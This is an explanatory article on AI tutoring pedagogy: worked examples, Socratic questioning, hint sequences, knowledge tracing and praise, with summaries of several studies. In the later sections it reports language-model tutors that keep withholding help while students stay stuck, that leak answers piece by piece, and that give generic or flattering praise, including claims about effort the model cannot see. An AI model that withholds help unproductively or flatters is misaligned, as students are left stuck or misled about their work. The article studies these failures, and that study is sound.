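> A similar equation is 3(x − 5) = 12. The 3 multiplies everything in the brackets, both the x and the 5, which gives 3x − 15 = 12. Adding 15 to both sides gives 3x = 27, and dividing by 3 gives x = 9. What would you change in your own line, 4x − 3 = 20?

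The student sees every step of the worked example and still has to correct their own line. The example should have the same structure as the student's equation, because Sweller and Cooper found no benefit for problems with a different structure. Atkinson and colleagues recommend placing a matched practice problem close to each example, and the student's own equation serves as that problem.

The student might swap the numbers and copy the pattern without understanding it, and a strict judge could then say that the tutor had left only a trivial step. Asking "Why did the 5 become 15?" makes this kind of copying harder, but Hahn and colleagues point out that adding prompts to examples doesn't reliably improve learning.

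When to show a parallel example depends on what the student knows. In Hou and colleagues' study, the tutor that adjusted its help offered one only after a pointer and a more specific hint had failed. Learners used the help in 37% of rounds after the pointer and 22% after the example, but only those who were still stuck saw the example. A complete beginner should probably see one sooner, for instance right after answering "the x" when the tutor asks what the 4 multiplies.

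The tutor's instructions have to allow worked examples. An algebra scenario in *LearnLM* includes the instruction "you don't solve problems for your students", which a model could take as also forbidding a worked example of a similar problem. A better rule would forbid solving the student's own problem but permit a full solution to a similar one.

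## Active learning and Socratic questioning

Active learning requires students to produce something, such as an answer, an explanation or an attempt at a problem, because they can read a worked example without thinking about it. A chatbot can encourage active learning through Socratic questioning, which leads a student to an idea through questions instead of stating it. Researchers have argued for more than half a century about whether beginners learn more this way than from a clear explanation.

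### Four ways to take part in a chat

Chi and Wylie (2014), in *The ICAP Framework*, point out that advice such as "get students to think" doesn't tell a teacher what to do. They sort what students visibly do into four modes and predict that students learn most in the interactive mode, followed by the constructive, active and passive modes (hence ICAP). The table applies these modes to the student who expanded 4(x − 3) = 20 as 4x − 3 = 20.

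| Mode | What the student does | Example in a tutoring chat | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Receives information | Reads the tutor's explanation of brackets | Recalls it in the same context |
| Active | Selects, copies or repeats | Copies out the tutor's line 4x − 12 = 20 | Applies it to similar problems |
| Constructive | Produces something that goes beyond the material | Explains in their own words why the 3 becomes 12 | Transfers it to new problems |
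| Interactive | Exchanges ideas with a partner, each building on the other's | Defends 4x − 3, considers the tutor's objection and revises the explanation | Reaches ideas that neither partner had at the start |

Chi and Wylie use "active" in a narrower sense than it has in "active learning". They count choosing from a menu or answering yes or no as only active, so a chat isn't interactive just because the student has to reply. They accept a computer as a partner if it responds to the content, but both sides have to contribute ideas and take turns often. A student who types "ok" after each paragraph of a tutor's long explanation is still being lectured.

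The mode depends on what the student does, whatever the tutor intended. A student who is asked why the 3 becomes 12 may just copy the tutor's own sentence. Identifying the mode therefore requires reading the student's messages as well as the tutor's. Even then, visible behaviour is an imperfect guide, because a student who types nothing may be thinking hard.

Chi and Wylie describe one experiment that compared all four modes. Students learning materials science read a text, read and highlighted it, worked alone to interpret a graph of the same information, or interpreted the graph with a partner. Learning improved by around 8% to 10% from each mode to the next. However, the two graph groups never saw the text, so the material changed along with the mode.

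Self-explanation, the constructive activity closest to tutoring, is explaining what a sentence or solution step means, or why the step is justified. In a 1997 study of students learning evolutionary biology, which Chi and Wylie reanalysed, those who explained the material did better on later tests than those who summarised it, and those who only listened did worst. Many of the summaries did not go beyond the given text. Chi and Wylie also cite research in which self-explaining helped students replace a deeper misconception, that blood circulates in one loop instead of two.

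They suggest that much of what human tutors do works because it prompts this kind of thinking. Tutors ask "what else?" or leave a sentence for the student to finish. "What does it multiply?" is a prompt of this kind, even though the answer may be only a few words.

Activities that get students to construct something are hard to design. Chi (2018) describes a five-year project that taught the framework to schoolteachers. Students learned significantly more from constructive activities than from active ones, but the teachers had little success designing constructive and interactive activities. A developer writing instructions for an AI tutor probably faces the same difficulty.

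### Evidence from lecture halls

The best-known evidence for active learning comes from university courses. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) pooled 225 studies that compared traditional lectures with courses that included at least some active learning. Active learning raised scores on exams and similar tests by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 68th percentile. On average, 21.8% of students failed with active learning and 33.8% with lectures. The effect on scores was about as large in the 16 comparisons that assigned students at random or had them try both methods.

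These courses all had students do something, but otherwise they had little in common. Some teachers spent 10 to 15% of class time on questions that students answered with clickers, while others gave no lectures at all. Freeman and colleagues didn't have the data to say which activities worked best or whether more was better. A later meta-analysis, *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures*, covered a single well-defined method and found a smaller effect on scores, 0.29, but almost the same reduction in failures.

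The teachers in Freeman's studies had also volunteered to use active learning, so they may have been unusually good at it. Even people who know the research well can need several attempts to make it work. Casper, Eddy and Freeman (2019) report in *True Grit* that their first two attempts to bring a highly structured course to a university with nearly open enrolment had no benefit or made results worse. The third design, which combined preparation videos, intensive work in class and weekly practice exams, raised performance for all students.

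This doesn't show that a tutor should ask questions instead of explaining. The comparison group sat through lectures, whereas the tutor is choosing between a question and an explanation after the algebra student has already attempted the problem by writing 4x − 3 = 20.

### What a Socratic tutor can ask

A Socratic tutor might begin by finding out what the student already knows: "How would you work out 4(10 − 3)?" A student who answers 28 can handle brackets that contain only numbers, and the tutor can build on that. A student who answers 37 has multiplied the 10 but not the 3, so the misunderstanding isn't about x.

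The tutor could also ask the student to justify a step: "How did you get from 4(x − 3) to 4x − 3?" The student might say that the 4 belongs to the x because they are next to each other, or might notice the slip while explaining it. The tutor should respond differently in each case. It should also sometimes ask about correct steps, because if it asks for reasons only after mistakes, students will soon learn to take the question as a sign that they are wrong.

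A counterexample shows the student that a rule is wrong without giving them the right one. The tutor might say, "Try x = 5 in 4(x − 3) and in 4x − 3. Do you get the same number?" The student gets 8 and 17, which shows that the two expressions aren't equivalent, but they still have to work out why. The student must already know how to substitute a number for x to answer this question.

Finally, the tutor can ask the student to check the answer: "You got x = 5.75. How could you test that?" A student who puts 5.75 back into the equation will learn that something is wrong but not where. Checking answers this way is also a habit the student can use when no tutor is available.

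Some questions don't require the student to reason. Suppose a student expands 4(x + 3) as 4x + 3. "Shouldn't the 3 be a 12?" gives the student the correction. "So the 4 multiplies both terms, right?" gives away the rule and asks only for agreement. "Does that make sense?" gives nothing away, but a student can say yes out of politeness. A developer could test each question by asking whether a student who knows nothing about expanding brackets could easily give the expected reply.

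### The dispute over guidance

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, argue that teachers should show beginners what to do and how to do it. They criticize teaching that leaves learners to discover essential information for themselves. They accept that people construct their own knowledge, but deny that giving them only partial information helps them do it better. They base their argument on cognitive load theory, and suggest that a person may be able to process only two or three new items at once.

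The worked-example experiments are some of the strongest evidence in "Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work". The paper also cites Clark's review of about 70 studies, which described several where weaker students scored lower after loosely guided teaching than before it. Weaker students who chose the less guided version of a course tended to like it, even though they learned less. All three authors agree that teachers can relax guidance as students gain expertise.

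Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007), in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*, reply that Kirschner and colleagues were wrong to group problem-based and inquiry learning with unguided discovery. They agree that there is little evidence for unguided discovery, but in the courses they defend, teachers break up tasks, ask students to explain their thinking and give hints without the final answer. Teachers also explain things directly, usually after students meet a problem that requires the explanation. In one experiment they cite, students learned much more from a lecture on memory if they had first tried to explain data from real memory experiments.

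Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007), in *Why Minimally Guided Teaching Techniques Do Not Work*, object that the comparison group in the memory experiment had seen only a summary, not the data, so the two groups differed in more than whether they had tried to explain something. They agree that scaffolding is better than nothing, but call a complete solution "the ultimate scaffold". They reason that if a hint helps by reducing the search, the full solution should help more.

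Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, developed a method called productive failure. Students first attempt a problem on a concept they haven't been taught, and usually fail. A teacher then compares their ideas with the correct solution and shows what matters and why, according to researchers who work on the method, writing in Times Higher Education.

Kapur and Tanmay Sinha's meta-analysis, *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021), covers 53 studies that compared attempting problems before instruction with the reverse order. Attempting problems first had an advantage of 0.36 standard deviations. This is better evidence than the memory experiment because students in both groups solved problems and received instruction.

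*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) reports much weaker evidence from a course at ETH Zurich. Students who tried optional exercises before five key lectures had a pass rate 20 percent higher than the usual 55 percent. But about 40 percent of the class skipped the exercises, and students who do optional work would probably pass more often anyway.

Researchers disagree about how well students learn from a tutor that withholds answers. Sweller and colleagues would expect a beginner to learn less from such a tutor than from a complete solution, however good the hints, but would expect this difference to shrink and then reverse as the student improved. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues would expect students to learn well if the tutor's hints made the problem manageable and the tutor explained when they needed it. Kapur's findings suggest that withholding answers helps at the start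 of a new topic if a full explanation follows.

None of them recommends withholding an explanation from a beginner indefinitely. Productive failure also differs from Socratic questioning, because a tutor that answers every wrong line with a helpful question gives students little chance to develop their own failed solution.

### An experiment on explaining and asking

Until recently, AI tutors that withheld answers had shown modest results. In the high-school trial mentioned earlier, a GPT-4 tutor limited to hints avoided the harm done by the unrestricted chatbot, but its students learned no more than classmates who used a textbook and notes. In November 2026, Michael Asher, Meng Cao and Paulo Carvalho of Carnegie Mellon University published *Turning Errors into Successes*, which directly compares explanations with Socratic tutoring.

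The researchers recruited 400 American adults, aged about 40 on average, who had failed to write a simple constraint equation, which expresses a limit such as the amount of fencing available for a rectangular yard. Each person attempted three practice problems about fences, one with a gate, one with internal dividers, and one made of materials with different prices. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt.

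One group saw only the correct equation. Another also got a diagram and a general explanation written in advance. A third group got the same material, and after a mistake, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also wrote two or three sentences about that specific error. The last group entered a chat in which the same model asked guiding questions and withheld the answer. If there was still no correct equation after six replies, the tutor gave the answer and explained it.

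In a sample chat, a yard needs 500 feet of fencing and has a 10-foot gate in one of the sides of length x. The participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor first asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the participant correctly gave 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked how the gate changed this, and the participant removed an entire side. When the tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or only 10 feet, the participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

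The Socratic tutor led people to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors, or 64%. Everyone then took a test without help. The table shows scores on the three questions that were harder versions of the practice problems, practice time, and how strongly people agreed, on a six-point scale, that the session was frustrating.

| Feedback | Test score | Minutes of practice | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
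| Correct answer only | 41% | 6.8 | 3.13 |
| General explanation | 48% | 6.8 | 3.23 |
| General and personalised explanation | 42% | 7.3 | 3.05 |
| Socratic chat | 54% | 13.3 | 2.53 |

The Socratic group scored 0.24 standard deviations above the average of the two explanation groups, after adjustment for earlier knowledge. The researchers had predicted no benefit. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the group had no detectable advantage on the other two questions. One involved a fence with a missing side, like the screening problem, and the other combined several features.

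Personalised explanations scored 0.16 standard deviations below general ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The personalised sentences were added to the general explanation, so they may have been redundant or just more to read. The experiment doesn't show how a personalised explanation would do on its own.

People in the Socratic group found the session more interesting (by 0.38 standard deviations) and less frustrating (by 0.39) than people in the explanation groups did, and they felt better prepared for the test (by 0.52). The chat reduced the sense of effort and emotional drain most for people with the lowest starting scores, although the researchers had worried that questions would frustrate them. Elsewhere in the study, ratings were a poor guide to learning. People who received some form of explanation rated their feedback 0.45 standard deviations more helpful than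 people who saw only the answer did, but they did not score reliably higher.

This is weak evidence against the prediction that a full explanation always beats hints for beginners. The Socratic group practised for nearly twice as long, and the others might have caught up by spending that time on more problems. Only the Socratic group could correct a wrong equation, so the second attempt may have mattered more than the questions. The test came straight after practice, so it didn't measure what people would remember a week later. The tutor also had to give the answer when its questions failed, so the experiment supports questioning up to a limit but doesn't test a tutor that never gives the answer.

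Among people in the Socratic group who got the same number of problems right on the first try, each error resolved was associated with a test score 0.41 standard deviations higher. The researchers suggest that turning a mistake into a success helps people learn and keeps them motivated. That may be true, but quicker learners would also resolve more of their errors and do better on the test.

### Where language models go wrong

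A tutor can obey an instruction to ask questions and still give away the solution piece by piece. In the sample chat, the tutor's last message mentioned subtracting the 10-foot opening, which left the participant little to do except write −10 in the right place. That may have been the right amount of help after two failed attempts, but the judge that Macina and colleagues used in training might count it as answer leakage.

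Training can also make models press students for reasons, which models rarely do by default. After training, Macina and colleagues' tutors asked for justifications more than twice as often, even though they were not explicitly rewarded for it.

Questioning can also go on too long, as it did with Google's early tutors, because an instruction to withhold the answer doesn't specify when to stop. The Carnegie Mellon researchers used ordinary program code to check each equation, switch the model to new instructions after six unsuccessful replies, and end the chat after eight. They also instructed the model not to ask a follow-up question or extend the problem once a participant was right.

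Socratic questioning is hardest to use with a student who lacks the knowledge that the question depends on. If the tutor breaks the problem into smaller questions, the student may not be able to answer those either. The researchers expect Socratic tutoring to help most when a student can't solve a problem alone but can answer the smaller questions. They predict that students who are further behind will need teaching in the earlier skills first.

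If the algebra student has never learned what a number in front of a bracket means, the tutor can explain that and still leave the student something to work out:

> 4(x − 3) means four copies of x − 3 added together. What do you get if you write out all four and add them up?

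## Adaptive hints: how much help, and when to tell

A tutor that asks questions needs a plan for the student who can't answer them. Older tutoring programs gave increasingly specific hints and ended by telling the student what to write. A language model can produce any of those hints, but it often has no reliable way to choose between them.

### Hint sequences

LearnLab's *Hint sequence*, a reference page from a learning-research centre in Pittsburgh, describes the usual design. When a student asks for help, the program shows a hint with buttons below it. One button returns the student to the problem, and another shows the next hint, until the student reaches the last one, called the "bottom-out" hint.

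A sequence for the student who wrote 4x − 3 = 20 might have five levels:

| Level | What the hint does | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points to the principle | "This step uses the rule for multiplying out brackets." |
| 2 | Points to the place | "Look at the 4 in front of the brackets. What does it multiply?" |
| 3 | States the rule | "A number in front of brackets multiplies every term inside them." |
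| 4 | Applies the rule to this step | "You have multiplied the x by 4. Now multiply the 3 by 4 as well." |
| 5 | States the step | "Write 4x − 12 = 20." |

The last hint gives away one step, but the student still has to solve 4x − 12 = 20. A student who can't use the fourth hint needs the last one to continue, but some students click straight through the earlier hints to get it.

In this design the student decides when to see the next hint. A tutor that chooses how much help to give needs an estimate of what the student knows, a rule for giving more or less, and a rule for when to stop.

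### Estimating what a student knows

*Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing, which many tutoring programs have used since. The method treats each skill, such as expanding brackets, as something the student either knows or doesn't. The program can't observe whether the student knows a skill, so it estimates the probability that the student does and updates it after every attempt. The method has four parameters, shown here with example values from *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013).

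| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Chance that the student knows the skill at the start | 0.36 |
| Slip | Chance of a wrong answer from a student who knows the skill | 0.05 |
| Guess | Chance of a right answer from a student who doesn't | 0.30 |
| Learn | Chance of learning the skill at each attempt | 0.10 |

Suppose the student writes 4x − 3 = 20. The chance that a student knows the skill and slips is 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.018. The chance that a student doesn't know it and fails to guess is 0.64 × 0.70 = 0.448. The probability that this student knows how to expand brackets is therefore:

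> 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.448) = 0.039

The student may also have learned the skill from the attempt, so the program adds a tenth of the remaining probability:

> 0.039 + 0.961 × 0.10 = 0.135

One wrong line has reduced the estimate from 0.36 to about 0.14. If the student then expands brackets correctly on four problems in a row, the estimate rises to 0.40, 0.71, 0.90 and 0.97. The tutor can treat the skill as mastered, and stop setting bracket problems, once the estimate reaches 0.95, the threshold in *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*. This student would pass it on the fourth problem.

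The method is crude. It usually assumes that students never forget, and it treats "idk" and 4x − 3 as equally wrong, although only 4x − 3 reveals the misunderstanding. It is also poor at detecting when a student is stuck. With these values, the estimate never falls below about 0.11, however often the student fails, because the model assumes a 10% chance of learning on every attempt.

### More help after failure, less after success

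In contingent tutoring, the tutor gives more specific help after a failure and less after a success. Heather and David Wood set out this rule in 1999, building on studies of human tutors.

Hou and colleagues turned this into an explicit procedure for the adaptive Python tutor described earlier. For each decision in a program, such as whether to add a surcharge before or after a discount, the tutor starts at level 1. Each time the learner doesn't use the help, the tutor moves up one level, until it reaches the parallel example. If the learner doesn't use that either, the tutor answers the question itself and moves on to the next decision. As soon as the learner uses the help, the tutor goes back to level 1.

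The adaptive tutor gave away the full answer in 6% of sessions, compared with 16% for the tutor that only asked questions. The question-only tutor had no intermediate help to offer, so it gave the answer when learners gave up or had been stuck for too long. Learners also found the adaptive tutor less frustrating, with an average rating of 2.44 out of 5, compared with 2.73 for the other tutor. The study didn't measure learning, but it suggests that a tutor can give more help during a problem without giving away more of the solution.

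Recognising success was the hard part. The researchers examined 515 occasions on which the tutor had reduced its help, and only 282 followed an answer to its question. Often the learner had fixed the plan or the code without replying. Whether a message was about the right decision seemed to matter more than whether it was long and careful, which was not a particularly good sign. When the message was about the right decision, the tutor later had to give away 29% of the decisions still open, compared with 40% when it wasn't. In the algebra example, a good explanation of why you divide by 4 at the end would not be a reason to stop helping with brackets.

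### A model told to "adapt"

A developer can also tell a language model to "adapt to the student's level". The model may respond sensibly to the conversation, but it keeps no explicit estimate of what the student knows unless the developer adds one. Without that estimate, the developer has no number to compare with a threshold and can't easily check why the model gave a small hint instead of a large one. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) adds that a general-purpose model may not have information about the local curriculum, including which skills a class has covered.

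In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) tested whether models use the information they have about a student. They took 75 moments from sessions in which children solved linear equations with an older tutoring program while a parent helped. GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models suggested what the parent might say next. The researchers then removed one kind of information at a time, such as the student's wrong steps or the skills involved, and checked whether the suggestions changed.

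Only one of the 15 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, which is about what chance would produce. But the test was very strict, because it measured each change against the differences between randomly paired replies, which are bound to differ a lot since most pairs were about different problems. The models are also old, so this is weak evidence about current tutors.

Developers rarely build tutors that use a model of the learner to decide what to do. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutoring with language models. In 62 of them, the tutor had an explicit teaching policy, such as asking guiding questions. Only 20 had an explicit model of the learner, and only 14 used it to choose what the tutor did. Tests give developers little reason to change this. According to *The learner who does not learn* (2026), they mostly score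 separate tutoring skills and seldom check whether a tutor adapts its teaching to how much the student knows.

### When students stay stuck

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a tutor's first attempt to help fails. It analyses 1,260 sessions, with 20,462 student messages, from an introductory chemistry course at an American university. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and helped students plan solutions to eight assigned problems. Its instructions included four scripted questions with their correct answers. It was also instructed never to solve the problem, to ask one question at a time, and to give "increasingly specific, targeted hints" after a wrong or incomplete answer.

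Two people who knew chemistry labelled 166 messages to settle the definitions. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled another 230, and people checked every label and corrected any mistakes. The model's labels agreed with the corrected ones at about 0.8 out of 1, after adjusting for chance, so the researchers used the model to label the remaining sessions.

They counted a student as stuck, or at an impasse, after a wrong, incomplete or vague answer, an answer hedged with words like "I think", or a request for help. They counted the student as recovered if the next message was completely correct. This definition of an impasse is broad, since a hedged answer counts even if it is right. They found 6,630 such messages in 4,170 episodes, and just over half came while students were working out which concepts applied.

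The longer students stayed stuck, the less likely they were to recover. After the first message in which they were stuck, 39.7% recovered in the next one. This fell to 32.6% after the second, 26.2% after the third and 18.8% after the sixth or later. Among students who asked for help, recovery fell from 47.0% to 12.5%.

The tutor's help often didn't change, despite the instruction to make hints more specific. After a scripted question had failed, the tutor mainly responded with another scripted question in 299 cases and by addressing the student's error in 88. Students recovered 28.1% of the time after another scripted question and 39.8% of the time after the tutor addressed the error. Across all sessions, the recovery rate was 20 percentage points higher with a scripted question at the first stuck message, but only 3 points higher by the fourth. For addressing the error, the difference grew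 from 5 points to 12.

Giving the answer outright was associated with slightly lower recovery throughout. This isn't strong evidence against doing so, because a student who has just received the answer may have nothing left to solve.

In one in five sessions, the student left after fewer than ten messages, without starting to carry out the solution. These students kept returning to which concepts applied. The tutor followed a script that determined when to move on, so it went on asking for concepts they couldn't supply.

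None of this proves that a different response would have helped. Students who are still stuck after four messages probably find the problem harder than those who recovered sooner, which could explain some of the decline. A correct next message also doesn't prove that the student has learned.

The researchers also had GPT-5.6 reply to 150 of the impasses using two short prompts. With only an instruction to act as a tutor, it gave a direct answer in 50.7% of replies. With an added instruction to guide the student instead of giving the answer, it asked a follow-up question every time and never gave even a partial hint. The chemistry tutor's real replies were more varied, with direct answers in 19.3% and hints in 39.3%. Its prompt was much more detailed, but it also ran on an older model, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

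A training target should penalise a tutor as heavily for leaving a student stuck as for giving the answer too soon. In both cases, the algebra student finishes without having learned to expand brackets. A test for answer leakage would only catch a tutor that writes out x = 8 at the start, and would give the model that only asked questions a perfect score. One way to penalise unproductive withholding would be to mark a tutor down whenever it repeats a kind of help that has already failed twice.

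### Adjusting the problems

A tutor can also adapt by changing the next problem instead of the hints. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students, after exclusions for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating. Everyone had the same lessons and the same GPT-4o chatbot, instructed not to give direct answers. The researchers randomly assigned about half the students to a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard within each module. For the others, an algorithm picked the difficulty of each problem from four levels.

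Ordinary knowledge tracing would have worked poorly here. Students rarely got a program right the first time, often because of small typos, and had to keep trying until it worked. The algorithm therefore estimated how many serious attempts a student needed. A language model read successive versions of each program and counted only those that changed the logic or approach.

The algorithm describes a student by the number of attempts they need at the start, the number they would still need after plenty of practice, and how fast they improve. If a student needs E attempts now and would eventually need c, the predicted number after one more problem is:

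> c + (E − c) × e^(−s(1.2 + d))

Here, s is the student's learning speed, and d is the difficulty of the problem, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. For a student with E = 4, c = 1 and s = 0.2, the formula predicts 3.4 attempts after an easy problem and 2.3 after a very hard one. The researchers built in the assumption that harder problems teach more.

The algorithm has to estimate these numbers, so it starts with many possible student profiles based on earlier data. After each problem, it gives more weight to the profiles that best predicted the student's attempts. It then simulates up to ten problems ahead, 50 times for each difficulty level, and picks the level with the best average score. A problem scores 1 if its difficulty suits the student's estimated progress and loses 0.25 for each level it is too easy or too hard. This keeps the algorithm from always choosing the hardest problem.

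Students given the adjusted problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken on paper, enough to move someone from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching instructions and found no meaningful difference in exam scores.

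Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the adjusted sequence spent about three more minutes on each, according to the education news outlet The Hechinger Report. Their problems were also harder on average, so the benefit may come partly from harder practice and not only from a better match to each student. Chung and colleagues argue that difficulty alone can't explain the gain, but they rely on pilot data from only 28 students.

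The trial also doesn't show how much the language model's analysis of students' work contributed. In the researchers' simulations, leaving this analysis out of the starting estimate lowered the average score only from 0.942 to 0.935.

Chung and colleagues write that the gain of 0.15 standard deviations is equivalent to six to nine months of schooling "by some estimates". They assume that students in strong school systems improve by 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year. They caution that these figures may differ between subjects, and Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". It is probably better to ignore the conversion, because a beginner's score on a Python exam should rise by far more than 0.15 standard deviations during any decent five-month Python course, which makes average yearly progress at school a poor comparison. The gain might be smaller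 for less motivated students, since those in the study had volunteered for a course that could help their college applications.

### Taking help away

Fading means withdrawing support as a student stops needing it. If the algebra student needed the fourth hint for 4(x − 3) = 20 but expands the next two brackets correctly, the tutor should stop mentioning brackets and let the student work.

AI tutors lack this part of adaptation most often. Hou and colleagues found only one earlier language-model tutor that both increased and reduced its help within a conversation. Fading from one problem to the next is also hard to study. For example, the tutoring data in *Representation Learning to Study Temporal Dynamics in Tutorial Scaffolding* (2026) had no student identifiers, so the researchers couldn't track students across problems.

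Test scores alone can mislead a tutor. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a set of teaching tasks for AI systems, includes a case about two invented learners, Avery and Blair, who practise the same six-step procedure. Avery fails the two hardest steps while getting little or no help. Blair gets every step right before the tutor says anything, but the tutor keeps giving detailed help. A week later, Avery scores 5 out of 6 and Blair scores 3.

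Under the contingent rule, Blair needs less help, even though the scores seem to show the opposite, because Blair has had no chance to practise alone. Avery needs more help on the two steps that went wrong. To apply this rule, a tutor needs a record of whether the student succeeded at each step before getting any help, and how much help followed. A developer has to make sure the tutor keeps that record, and has to train it on more than one problem at a time, or it will have no incentive to fade its help.

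## Praise, encouragement and motivational language

Hints only help students who are still trying, so tutors mix praise with their questions and hints. Under Google's rubric, feedback should be encouraging whether the student is right or wrong. Language models write praise and encouragement easily, but praise can lower motivation as well as raise it, depending on what it is for and whether the student has earned it.

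### When feedback and praise backfire

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, pooled 607 comparisons between people who got feedback on a task and people who didn't. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but performance fell in 38% of the comparisons. Some of those falls were probably due to chance, since many of the studies were small. The average effect was 0.09 when the feedback included praise and 0.34 when it didn't. Kluger and DeNisi explain this by proposing that feedback works less well when it draws attention to the self and away from the task. The studies with praise may have differed from the others in other ways, so praise may not have caused the smaller effect.

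Mueller and Dweck (1998), in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, compared two kinds of praise. In their first experiment, 128 children aged about 10 to 12 solved some puzzles, and the experimenter told them all they had done well. Some also heard "You must be smart at these problems", others heard "You must have worked hard at these problems", and the rest heard nothing more. When asked what they wanted to do next, 67% of the children praised for intelligence chose problems they could expect to do well on, compared with 8% of those praised for effort. Everyone then did badly on a much harder set. On a third set, about as hard as the first, the children praised for intelligence did worse than they had at the start, while those praised for effort did better.

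This result has not always been replicated. Li and Bates (2019) repeated the procedure with schoolchildren in China and found that praising intelligence did not harm performance.

Praise can also be too strong. In *That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) had 240 children copy a Van Gogh painting. Each child then got a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the drawing "beautiful", called it "incredibly beautiful", or gave no praise. After the inflated praise, children with low self-esteem were less willing to try difficult drawings, while those with high self-esteem were more willing. The paper also reports that adults are especially likely to inflate praise for children with low self-esteem. A chatbot that praises a discouraged student more lavishly would make the same mistake.

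Mueller and Dweck's experiments are part of the research on growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their abilities. Researchers still dispute how much this belief matters for school results. Sisk, Burgoyne and colleagues (2018) found that programmes teaching a growth mindset raised achievement by only 0.08 standard deviations on average. In a large American trial by Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues (2019), an online programme lasting under an hour raised lower-achieving students' grades by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023) reviewed 63 studies, found an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and argued that even this probably came from weak study designs and selective publication.

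Those programmes teach students a belief and don't test praise, so the dispute over them doesn't settle how a tutor should word its feedback. But if whole lessons about effort do so little for grades, a few sentences from a tutor are unlikely to raise them.

### Rules a tutor could follow

Training for human tutors already turns this research into rules. *Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2025) includes the marking guide for a lesson on praise. Under the guide, good praise is sincere, specific and immediate, is not repeated often, and focuses on the learning process, not ability. A tutor who only writes "great job" doesn't get full credit. *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues* (2025) cites advice that tutors respond to mistakes by avoiding direct criticism and encouraging students to find and correct their own errors.

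The marking guide also requires tutors to praise effort, which is harder for a chatbot because it has access to a line of algebra but not the ten minutes of work behind it. "I can see how hard you worked" may therefore be false. The chatbot can safely mention effort that is visible in the chat, such as a third attempt or a corrected line. It also has no good way to judge ability from a few messages, so the rule against praising intelligence is worth keeping even if the effect Mueller and Dweck reported turns out to be small.

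The table applies these rules to the student who expanded 4(x − 3) = 20 as 4x − 3 = 20. The replies are invented.

| Student | Poor reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 4x − 3 = 20 | "Great work, you're nearly there!" | "Starting with the brackets is a sensible plan. What does the 4 multiply?" |
| Changes it to 4x − 12 = 20 | "You're a natural at algebra!" | "Yes. You went back and multiplied the 3 as well." |
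| Gets x = 8 | "Wow, absolutely incredible!" | "That's right. How could you check it?" |
| Writes "i hate this, im so stupid" | "You're really smart! So, what does the 4 multiply?" | "Being stuck on one line is annoying. Shall I work through a similar equation with you?" |

"Great work" is a poor reply to the first line because the line is wrong, and a student who skims may take it as permission to carry on. The better reply praises only the plan. It could also have praised the 4x, which is correct, but specific praise for part of a wrong line is a hint, since a student who reads "Your 4x is right" will probably look at the 3. A tutor trying to start with a small hint has to count its praise as part of the help.

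In the last row, the tutor responds to the frustration first and then changes the kind of help it offers, because repeating the same question after expressing sympathy would leave the student just as stuck.

Human tutors supervising an AI sometimes seem to find it necessary to change its pacing or tone. Eedi, an online maths-learning company, ran a trial with Google DeepMind in which 17 tutors checked LearnLM's messages before 165 British secondary-school students saw them. The tutors approved 82.3% of the messages with almost no changes. Of the edits they made, 44.3% managed the pace of the conversation and 19.5% softened a "transactional" tone. Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* describes the pacing edits as a response to the risk that the model's questioning would frustrate students, so the tutors may sometimes have stepped in before students were frustrated.

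### Praise that doesn't depend on the work

Developers often ask for encouragement without specifying when it should be given. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) studied a platform that gave feedback on a mock statistics exam in Munich. The platform's system instruction required GPT-4 to "consistently use positive, motivating language", for wrong answers as much as for right ones. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) found general praise in all 35 pieces of model-written feedback it examined. Students can't learn anything about their work from praise that every piece of work receives. Comments on progress were more useful, for example that a student's learning objectives had become clearer since the previous draft.

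The most careful measurement comes from Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*. They define excessive praise by comparing what a reply contains with what the situation warrants:

> excess praise = observed praise − warranted praise (or zero, if the result is negative)

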